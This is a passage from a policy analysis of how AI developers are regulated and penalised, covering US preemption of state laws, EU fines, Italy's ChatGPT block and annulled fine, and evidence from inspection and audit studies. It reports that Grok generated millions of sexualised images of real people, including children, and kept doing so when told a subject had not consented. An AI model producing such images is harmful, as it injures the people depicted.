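While Congress debates a federal law, the administration has tried to stop states from enforcing theirs. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws the administration considers burdensome. In March 2026, six Democratic senators led by Schatz introduced a bill to repeal the order, as Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports.

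A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress must override it, or a court must find that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Because there is no federal safety law for frontier models, a state law has little to conflict with. The threat to states' federal funding may be more effective, because a state can lose money long before a court rules.

Congress has come close to overriding state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would override state laws on AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use AI. FedScoop adds that states could keep laws of "general applicability". The Senate negotiators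 also considered blocking state laws on certain risks from AI models.

In California, the draft would probably suspend SB 53, because that law regulates the development of frontier models. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI would have a good chance of surviving under the exception for general laws, because it relies on laws that apply to every business. A broadly worded exception can leave much of state law in force. In *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, Stone (2026) warns companies not to drop their state compliance programmes even if another draft, by Senator Marsha Blackburn, becomes law.

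Supporters of an override argue that different rules in every state would slow American companies down. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the House draft, said that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make the country fall behind China while doing little for consumers. The burden on frontier developers is still small, because California and New York use the same thresholds and a company can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The argument would be much stronger if states began to require incompatible tests.

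How much a state loses if federal law overrides its own depends on what the federal law requires. The House draft has the same $1 million penalty as SB 53, but it would add audits by independent organisations supervised by the Commerce Department and require large developers to report critical safety incidents. NetChoice, an industry group, said the audits could put trade secrets at risk. A federal override without such duties would leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

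The order has not stopped the most active states. California sued OpenAI eleven months after Trump signed the order, and New York began registering developers. Newsom has also signed SB 813, on private verification bodies, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Smaller states that depend more on federal money may have quietly abandoned plans for bills, but there is no record of why a bill was never proposed.

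### Threats over European fines

The administration has no power over the European Commission's decisions, but it can retaliate against them. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, Trump threatened to open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which can lead to tariffs. That December, after the €120 million fine on X, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that might face restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's platform law, from entering the United States. Trump threatened the EU again after it fined Google €890 million in July 2026.

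A trade dispute would involve far more money than the fines. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point would add roughly €5 billion a year in duties if trade stayed the same, about six times the July fine. American importers and their customers would share that cost with European carmakers and drug companies that have nothing to do with AI. Commission officials may want to fine a developer while national governments worry about their exporters.

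The threats have not stopped the Commission, which fined X three months after Trump's first threat over Google and then fined Google again. The €890 million fine was well below the 10 per cent of worldwide turnover that the Digital Markets Act allows, but the Commission rarely approaches the maximum, so the amount is poor evidence that it gave way.

Pressure would be easier to hide in the timing of a case. If the Commission delays proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic into January, it might be responding to Washington, or its small staff might need the time. Even without knowing the reason, a developer will lower its estimate of p if it believes that American pressure makes a European penalty less likely.

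### Lobbying and election money

AI companies and their investors also try to influence the laws. Lobbying disclosures show OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent more than $26 million on all its interests. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It favours a single national policy over state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. These figures predate most of the midterm campaign.

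The $125 million equals about 22 hours of OpenAI's revenue, though OpenAI did not give the money. The spending could be a good investment for the industry. A law that delayed four launches by a week each would cost a developer about $920 million, at $33 million a day. A $125 million campaign would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a law passing by 14 percentage points, and several companies would share the benefit.

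Some AI developers lobby for regulation. IAPP relays a report that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a bill that Anthropic has promoted. An independent evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the release. The danger would have to threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and no other federal agency could order a developer to stop.

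Such a law would still constrain developers, because a court order can stop sales in a way that a $1 million fine cannot. It would also suit a large developer, because the company could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not compromise the evaluator's independence, and would have only one department to deal with.

It is much harder to show that the money changed a law. In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The act's penalties fell by 90 per cent in negotiations the following month. California cut its maximum penalty by the same proportion while business groups were calling it excessive. The timing in both cases is consistent with industry pressure having worked, but governors and legislators had other reasons to compromise, including the risk of a veto. Cruz's objection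 to the Schatz and Warner bill is on the public record, but linking it to a donation would be speculation.

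## ChatGPT in Italy and Grok's sexualised images: blocking orders and fines

Authorities can act without waiting for a new law if an existing one is usable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied for four and a half years when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It must also tell people what it does with their data and report most data breaches within 72 hours. National authorities can order a company to stop using the data, or fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four per cent of annual turnover is about fifteen days' average sales.

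Italy used the GDPR against ChatGPT in 2023. When Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began producing sexualised images of real people at the end of 2025, other authorities used their laws on online platforms and consumer protection.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

A bug in ChatGPT caused a data breach on 20 March 2023. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from press reports. Ten days after the breach, it issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal. The order amounted to a ban, because a chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and immediately offered to cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, so the Garante did not need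 internet providers to enforce the order.

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the changes the regulator then required of OpenAI, most of them by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice and show it to Italians before they registered. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. Instead, it had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

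OpenAI also had to ask users their age. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training and correct or erase false statements that ChatGPT made about them.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, introduced opt-out forms and created a way to erase information that people considered inaccurate. One form let users throughout the EU object to training on their data, and ANSA (2023) adds that some of the new information was available to people outside Europe.

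Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to, not because of a fine. The timing supports this, since OpenAI was cut off from its Italian users when it made the changes, and the Garante did not fine it until a year and a half later. OpenAI might have improved its privacy notice eventually, but without that pressure it is hard to explain why it did so within the Garante's deadline.

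The Garante had also told OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, a deadline more than two weeks after ChatGPT returned. It later found that OpenAI had not done so. This supports the same conclusion, because the company had less to lose by ignoring the authority once the service was back. However, this is only one demand, and OpenAI disputed the finding.

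### Nineteen months to a fine

The Garante continued its investigation after lifting the ban. The day count in the table starts at the data breach, although some of the alleged violations began with ChatGPT's launch almost four months earlier.

| Date | Event | Days since the data breach |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | Data breach | 0 |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante restricts ChatGPT | 10 |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns | 39 |
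| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of the alleged violations | 312 |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland recognises OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment | 332 |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts the fine | 593 |
| 20 December 2024 | The Garante announces the fine | 641 |
| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine | 732 |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the fine | 1,094 |

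The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that the company had not reported the data breach to the regulator, had not established a legal basis before training on personal data, and had told people too little about how it used their data. The regulator also penalised OpenAI for lacking age checks and for not running the required information campaign. OpenAI also had to run a new six-month campaign in the Italian media. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) calls the penalty the first generative AI fine under the GDPR.

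OpenAI thought the penalty was excessive and far above its revenue in Italy at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). But the GDPR bases its percentage cap on worldwide turnover, because otherwise a company could cheaply break the rules in every country where it earns little. The €15 million fine was below the €20 million maximum that applies to even the smallest firm. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* converts the fine to $15.6 million, slightly less than OpenAI earned in a day at its 2024 run rate. At its November 2026 rate, the company earns that much in under three hours.

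OpenAI had meanwhile replaced the models that ran ChatGPT at launch. A finding about how OpenAI had trained those models could still have set a precedent for later ones, but could not protect the people whose data it had already used.

Part of the delay came from the slow exchange of documents. The Garante sent questions in October 2023 and received the answers six weeks later. OpenAI then had time to submit a written defence and attend a hearing before the authority decided. The Garante also has a lot of other work. In 2025, the year after the fine, it carried out 130 inspections and received 4,288 complaints and 145,846 less formal reports, mostly about telemarketing, according to Cyber Security 360's *I due vincoli che pesano sull'enforcement italiano del GDPR*. These figures are a better guide to the authority's workload than to its chance of catching an AI developer, because inspections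 are not the only way to examine a company.

The case against Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, was no faster. The Garante opened an inquiry in November 2024 and fined the service's owner €158,000 twenty months later, in July 2026, according to Diritto.it's *Character.AI, multa del Garante per i dati dei minori*. Although the service was meant to exclude Europeans under 16, the Garante had created an account with a stated age of 15, a test that can take only minutes.

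### How an Irish subsidiary undid the fine

When a company operates across the EU, the GDPR gives the leading role to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only establishment. This "one-stop shop" saves the company from facing a separate case in every member state. A company with no EU establishment cannot use the one-stop shop, so any national authority can act against the company on that authority's own territory.

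OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary in February 2024, twenty days after the Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged violations.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the Irish authority took the lead. It had sent Ireland the part of the file on ongoing conduct and kept the rest. OpenAI replied that the whole case should have gone to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet decided it at that point.

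The court agreed with OpenAI and annulled the fine and the campaign order in full. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company creates its main EU establishment during a case, the authorities transfer the case to the country of that establishment. The opinion concerns "mainly" continuing violations, which the judge took to imply that it could also cover finished ones. The test was whether an authority had already issued a final decision.

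The judge also had practical objections to the Garante's approach. To determine which authority was responsible, a court would first have to decide whether each violation had ended. Two authorities could end up handling parts of the same case, as they had here.

The judgment's weakness is that Ireland may not be able to take the case either. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a European Law Blog article about the ruling, points out that the Irish authority's leading role depends on an OpenAI establishment that did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. If that role does not cover earlier conduct, no authority can punish that conduct. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, is more optimistic and presumes that Ireland will examine the alleged violations.

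The Board's opinion supports the law firm's reading, because transferring a case makes little sense if the new authority cannot decide it. But the opinion is only guidance, and the question may have to go to the EU's Court of Justice. Several other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, none had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026.

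The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. In March the Garante could still appeal, and in June ADVANT Nctm wrote that the Italian chapter was closed "for now". The judgment came almost three years after the data breach, and three years and three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. At the recent pace, the best AI model would change more than twenty times in either period.

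OpenAI did not have to pay the fine while the court considered it, but it had to provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. If the guarantee cost 1 per cent a year, OpenAI paid roughly €120,000 for it, plus legal fees. A developer that expects this outcome will treat F in the first section's inequality as almost zero, even if the authority catches it.

The judgment also gives other companies a reason to wait before establishing themselves in the EU. A developer could launch from abroad, open an Irish office when an authority starts a case, and obtain recognition before the authority decides. OpenAI set up its subsidiary before the Italian order, so the timing does not prove that it had this plan. An authority could respond by deciding faster. EU rules that apply from April 2027 give lead authorities fifteen months to draft a decision in a cross-border case, but they still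 leave a company time to open an office if the case begins without a lead authority.

### Decisions that stop at the border

Even a fine that a court upholds is hard to collect from a company with no money or property in the country. Italian officials can't seize a bank account in China by themselves, for example. They have more control over what a foreign company offers in Italy, because app stores and internet providers there must follow Italian law.

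In January 2025 the Garante used that control against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, barring the companies behind its chatbot from processing Italian users' data after they replied that European law did not apply to them. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the ban was still in force in March 2026 and attributes it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR.

OpenAI had accepted a very similar order within days. It wanted to sell in Europe and had the staff to answer the Garante's questions, while DeepSeek apparently did not think the Italian market was worth the trouble. A blocking order therefore changes a product only if the developer thinks the market is worth the effort of complying. The order against DeepSeek still reduces the use of Italians' data, but it gives the company no reason to treat anyone else's data differently.

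*Establish, Then Escape?* applies the Rome judgment's reasoning to DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no establishment in the EU. Under that reasoning, all of those cases could fail if DeepSeek opened an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before the first fine.

Having a company in the EU does not guarantee payment either. In Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, the regulator can collect a fine only after a court has confirmed it, and an appeal delays this. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, but a court annulled that fine too, nearly five years later and a few days before the Rome judgment. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but it sent the case back for the regulator to reassess the penalty, because the regulator had not properly assessed whether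 the company was at fault and whether the fine was proportionate.

Ireland's regulator has moved faster when trying to stop a practice. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to prevent X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month. After talks with the same regulator, Meta also paused training its models on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices and better ways to object. Neither company paid a fine, but in both cases the regulator acted before or during training, when stopping was still useful.

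### Grok's images and the order of events

Grok has its own app and also answers requests on X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly under the victims' own posts, so victims could detect the problem without an inspector. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days.

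| Date in January 2026 | What authorities did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British media regulator, demands an explanation from X by 9 January | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 9 | | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens an investigation | |
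| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X announces that Grok there will no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes |
| 16 | California orders xAI to stop producing the images | |
| 26 | The Commission opens formal proceedings | |

The first restriction came before any country had blocked Grok or any of the three investigations had begun. Public outrage and the regulators' early questions are the most likely causes. The restriction was weak because anyone willing to pay could get around it, and Grok's separate app was still available.

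The stronger restriction followed two national blocks and Ofcom's announcement. The threat of blocking probably mattered, because Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers cut off a service, and British ministers had publicly said they would support this. X also limited some of the changes by country, stopping Grok from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such pictures were illegal. Legal risk evidently shaped the design, since X would have had less reason to vary the rules by country if it had acted only to calm the public.

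The threat of blocking is harder to separate from the prospect of fines. The Commission opened proceedings twelve days after the main restriction, but X already knew that it could face them. The Commission had fined X €120 million only the month before, in a case that took almost two years. A fine from any new case was probably months or years away, while two countries had already blocked Grok, so the blocks were the more immediate pressure, although neither country is likely to be among xAI's largest markets.

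Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February, after X had promised them better safeguards. Yet in early February Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualised images of Reuters reporters, even when they told it that the person shown had not consented. The public posts had become less of a problem, but the model could evidently still make the images. A government that lifts a block in return for a promise needs to test the product before and afterwards.

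The three investigations rest on laws that address different parts of the problem.

| Authority | Legal basis | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| California's attorney general | Unfair Competition Law, and laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law |

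For a company with steady revenue, Ofcom's maximum fine equals about 36 days of sales and the Commission's about 22 days. Both are well above the AI Act's cap for general-purpose models, which is 3 per cent of annual revenue, or about 11 days. California's maximum depends on how many violations are counted, as in its lawsuit against OpenAI. If 1 per cent of the estimated 3 million images counted as one violation each, the total would be up to $75 million.

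The law Ofcom enforces covers X because people share content there. It does not cover every chatbot, and Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's separate app. The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the network. The AI Act contains a similar duty to assess systemic risks, but the Digital Services Act applies to X as a platform and does not require the Commission to prove anything about how xAI trained the model. Existing laws let both authorities act within weeks, but only where Grok was part of a social network.

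### The case against blocking

A blocking order also hurts people who use the product lawfully. Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe after ChatGPT went offline in 2023. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days, then recovered, partly because people found ways round the block. The economists also found a significant increase in the use of tools for evading internet restrictions.

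A determined user can evade a block by connecting through another country, but most customers won't bother, and businesses can hardly build a product on a service that their own country has barred. The developer therefore still loses most of its sales in the country that imposed the block. Suppose Italy provides 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. At the company's November 2026 revenue rate, 29 days without Italian sales would cost it about $79 million, nearly five times the annulled fine. If a quarter of those sales continued through evasion, the loss would still be about $60 million.

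A block can also punish a company before anyone proves it broke the law. The Garante restricted ChatGPT ten days after the data breach, and no court decided whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR. OpenAI could not have recovered its lost Italian sales if it had turned out to be innocent. Governments could also misuse this power to suppress criticism, by calling an inconvenient chatbot dangerous and blocking it.

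These are reasons to limit blocking orders in time and scope. The GDPR allows an authority other than the lead authority to take urgent measures on its own territory for at most three months. The Rome judgment left that power intact, so Italy could still act quickly against a company based in Ireland if the case were really urgent. In April 2023 the Garante also told OpenAI exactly how to end the restriction, which made the order less like a punishment.

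Indonesia and Malaysia blocked all of Grok, including its many harmless uses. Authorities could instead have ordered X to switch off only the image tools, but such an order works only if the developer cooperates, because an internet provider generally cannot block just one function of a chatbot.

The case for acting before a violation is proven is stronger for Grok than it was for ChatGPT. OpenAI could correct an inadequate privacy notice later, with limited harm in the meantime. But once others have copied a sexualised picture of a real person, nobody can reliably remove every copy, and a fine two years later does little for the victim. The evidence against Grok was also public from the start, so there was little risk of blocking an innocent company.

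### A new ban after eleven months

EU legislators amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December, eleven months after Grok's sexualised images began to spread on X.

This was still fast compared with the three years that the original Act took. Legislators saved time by adding the ban to a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the scandal, largely to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. If they had needed to start a new bill, the ban would probably have taken effect much later.

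xAI had restricted Grok on X within about three weeks, so the ban came too late to explain that change. Its value lies in covering products that the older laws miss, including an app that is not part of a social network. It also makes the system itself unlawful, so an authority need not wait for someone to share a picture.

A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with steady revenue, 7 per cent is about 26 days of sales, and it is more than twice the cap for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. Violations of the bans should also be easier to detect than a lab's careless risk assessment. An inspector can upload a photograph of a consenting colleague, tell the system that the person has not agreed to a sexual image, and see whether it makes one.

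## Inspections, fines and auditors in other industries

A test like that takes an inspector a few minutes, but nobody knows how much the prospect of being tested changes what a developer builds. No known controlled study compares AI developers that face more inspections, fines or publicity with similar developers that face less.

A randomized trial of inspections would be hard to run on frontier AI developers. Suppose an authority chose three of six developers at random for extra inspections. There are 20 ways to pick three companies from six, so even if the inspections had no effect, all three inspected developers would turn out safer than the other three one time in 20. Developers also follow each other's cases, so inspecting one may change how the others behave. The worst accidents are too rare to be used to compare the two groups.

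Researchers have had more success studying enforcement in factories and workshops, because there are many of them and outsiders can measure the injuries and pollution they cause. These studies are the closest available evidence on how much an extra inspector, an independent auditor or a small fine achieves.

### Random safety inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 eligible ones that the agency had not selected. Each pair came from the same industry and region and had a similar number of employees. Levine (2012) explained the results to a congressional subcommittee in testimony with the same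 title.

Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. The decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. The study found no sign that inspections harmed the businesses, and 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms closed, against 5.6 per cent of the others. But the estimated effect on sales is imprecise, ranging from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so a moderate fall could have gone undetected.

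The team counted injuries from insurance claims instead of companies' safety logs. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and make firms fill them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection while actual injuries fall. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large American factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Incident reports from AI developers will be just as hard to interpret. If California receives twice as many next year, its developers may have had more accidents or may only have started looking for them.

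Levine also warned against judging voluntary schemes by their members' records. The federal agency runs one that admits only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average, so its members would look safe even if the scheme had no effect. Comparing the EU Code of Practice's signatories with Meta, which did not sign, could mislead in the same way, because companies that already did most of what the Code requires had the least reason not to sign.

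The firms in the study each had a single site and averaged 34 employees. An inspector can point out a hazard the owner of such a firm has never noticed, but a frontier developer usually knows more about its models than any inspector. An inspection might still help by making managers deal with a problem their staff have already found, such as the June alert at OpenAI.

### Why extra inspections achieved little in Gujarat

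An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat was less encouraging. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The sample contained 960 plants, according to a summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, from J-PAL, the research network that helped run the trial.

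The regulator normally targeted the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections it chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that compliance barely changed.

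Random inspections mostly went to plants that were unlikely to face heavy penalties. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) calculated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as a normal one, because the regulator largely reserved expensive penalties for extreme polluters.

Early results from the same experiment suggest another reason. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, reported that inspections rose from about two to four a year per plant, and that the regulator cited the extra-inspection plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. Their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute this to sanctions still being several steps away. In the deterrence inequality,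 p depends on the likelihood of both discovery and punishment, and the extra inspections had raised only the likelihood of discovery.

The California firms also had more to gain by complying. Levine estimated that an inspection saved an employer and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. In Gujarat, a plant that cleaned its waste water paid for chemicals and power, while the benefit went to people downstream. Many plants reportedly did not bother to run the treatment equipment they had installed under pressure from the regulator. Frontier developers likewise have more to gain from complying with rules that prevent harm to their customers than with rules that prevent harm to strangers.

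An authority that oversees six developers can visit all of them, so it needs discretion mainly over where to look inside each company. The AI Office could concentrate on the most capable internal models and on alerts that staff dismissed. But a developer can learn what inspectors usually examine and neglect the rest. A few random checks would guard against that.

Better information would make targeting more useful. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, even though chimneys and drains stay in one place. Guessing which unreleased AI model is dangerous is harder, which is a good argument for requiring developers to report on models in training.

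### Auditors who depend on their clients

Gujarat's plants also had to commission an environmental audit every year. A court created the system in 1996 because inspections were not working. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict on paper. Each four-person team needed relevant degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row.

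Plants that reported what they paid for an audit had paid about 24,000 rupees ($510) on average. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Therefore, many auditors probably had not taken all the measurements in their reports. Several of the most reputable auditors told the researchers they had cut back or left the business because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

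The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For 233 of them, the researchers changed the auditors' position in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated the measurements after a random 20 per cent of visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

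The table shows how often readings for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. An auditor who wanted to please a client would invent a reading in that range.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Independent readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

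The reform removed more than half of the false readings in that range, though auditors still reported far too many. More importantly, plants with the reformed audits polluted less when the researchers measured their emissions about six months after the last visit. Duflo and colleagues infer that plants expected honest reports to bring penalties. Better auditing would probably have changed nothing if plants had known that the regulator ignored the reports.

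Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, nobody can tell which of them caused the results. A government that copied only the random assignment might see weaker results. The plants were also small or medium-sized, and about 30 per cent of them submitted no audit in a typical year, mostly without punishment.

These results are a serious warning about audits that AI developers commission themselves. Under both the Illinois law and the White House accord, the developer is the auditor's customer. Gujarat had rules on auditors' qualifications, certification and length of service, and its auditors still reported what their clients wanted. California's planned register of AI auditors therefore addresses a smaller part of the problem than it might seem.

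AI developers can also influence an audit by deciding what it covers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which week outside researchers could examine. In Gujarat, by contrast, every auditor had to measure the same pollutants.

A state could cheaply copy most of the Gujarat reform by charging each developer a fixed fee, choosing the auditor, setting the scope and paying a second team to repeat a sample of the work. If an audit cost $10 million, OpenAI would earn the fee in under two hours. Finding auditors is harder. More auditors volunteered in Gujarat than the experiment needed, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and several of those already work for developers. Rechecking is also less conclusive, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas they would agree on how much dust is in a chimney. They should still agree on simpler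 matters, such as whether the company ran a test it promised or answered an alert.

### One press release and 210 inspections

In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations. It sent them to local newspapers, normally when the penalties came to at least $40,000, according to slides by Johnson (2022). This threshold created a natural experiment, because a firm with a penalty just above $40,000 is much like one with a penalty just below, except that its neighbours are likely to read about the violations.

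*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the threshold for press releases to study how publicity about one workplace affected others. After a press release, the other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement. Duke University's *One press release OSHA violations yields compliance equal 210 inspections* puts the improvement at 73 per cent and says that nearby firms responded more than if OSHA had inspected each of them directly.

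An authority that publicizes its penalties still needs inspectors. OSHA had to inspect a workplace and impose a penalty before it had anything to announce, so publicity multiplies the value of inspections that find violations.

The effect also depends on who learns of the violation. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved safety to avoid a costly reaction from their workers, and the American Economic Association's article on his research notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect. AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, so a developer has reason to care what they think. Customers are less likely to put pressure on a developer, since they readily bought GPT-6 after the break-ins.

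The figure of 210 will not apply to frontier developers. A press release in an American town could reach hundreds of employers that had never thought about OSHA. Every frontier developer already knows when an authority takes action against a rival, but it may not know what the authority objected to. A published decision explaining which test was inadequate would give the other developers something to act on.

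### When a small fine makes things worse

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. A teacher had to stay behind when parents missed the four o'clock deadline for collecting their children. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine after the sixteenth week. The averages below are calculated from the figures for each centre.

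| Period | Late arrivals a week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals a week, centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation, reflected in the paper's title, is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher and now felt they were buying a service. The paper gives equal weight to a second explanation. The contract had never said what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Once the fine was set at 10 shekels, they could infer that the worst consequence was small. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that once many parents came late, each additional one caused the teacher less trouble.

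The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, found that nobody had checked the research assistants' records from the experiment for accuracy, and he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), Nick Brown doubts that the study took place exactly as described, partly because the number of children in each centre never seems to change. His point about the number of children is weak, since the paper gives a single enrolment figure for each centre and makes no claim about weekly attendance.

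In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres, recorded each family separately and arranged for Rubinstein to call the managers. Lateness rose again, and it rose most among families that had often been late before. But this was a short draft by the same two researchers, so it is less reassuring than an independent replication.

Other researchers later looked for the effect with an online survey, discussed in the comments on the Freakonomics post, and did not find it. Respondents said that a fine would make them come on time and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. People may not predict their own behaviour well, particularly when the honest answer is embarrassing, so the survey is weak evidence against a field experiment. But it is still a reason not to assume that the original result holds everywhere.

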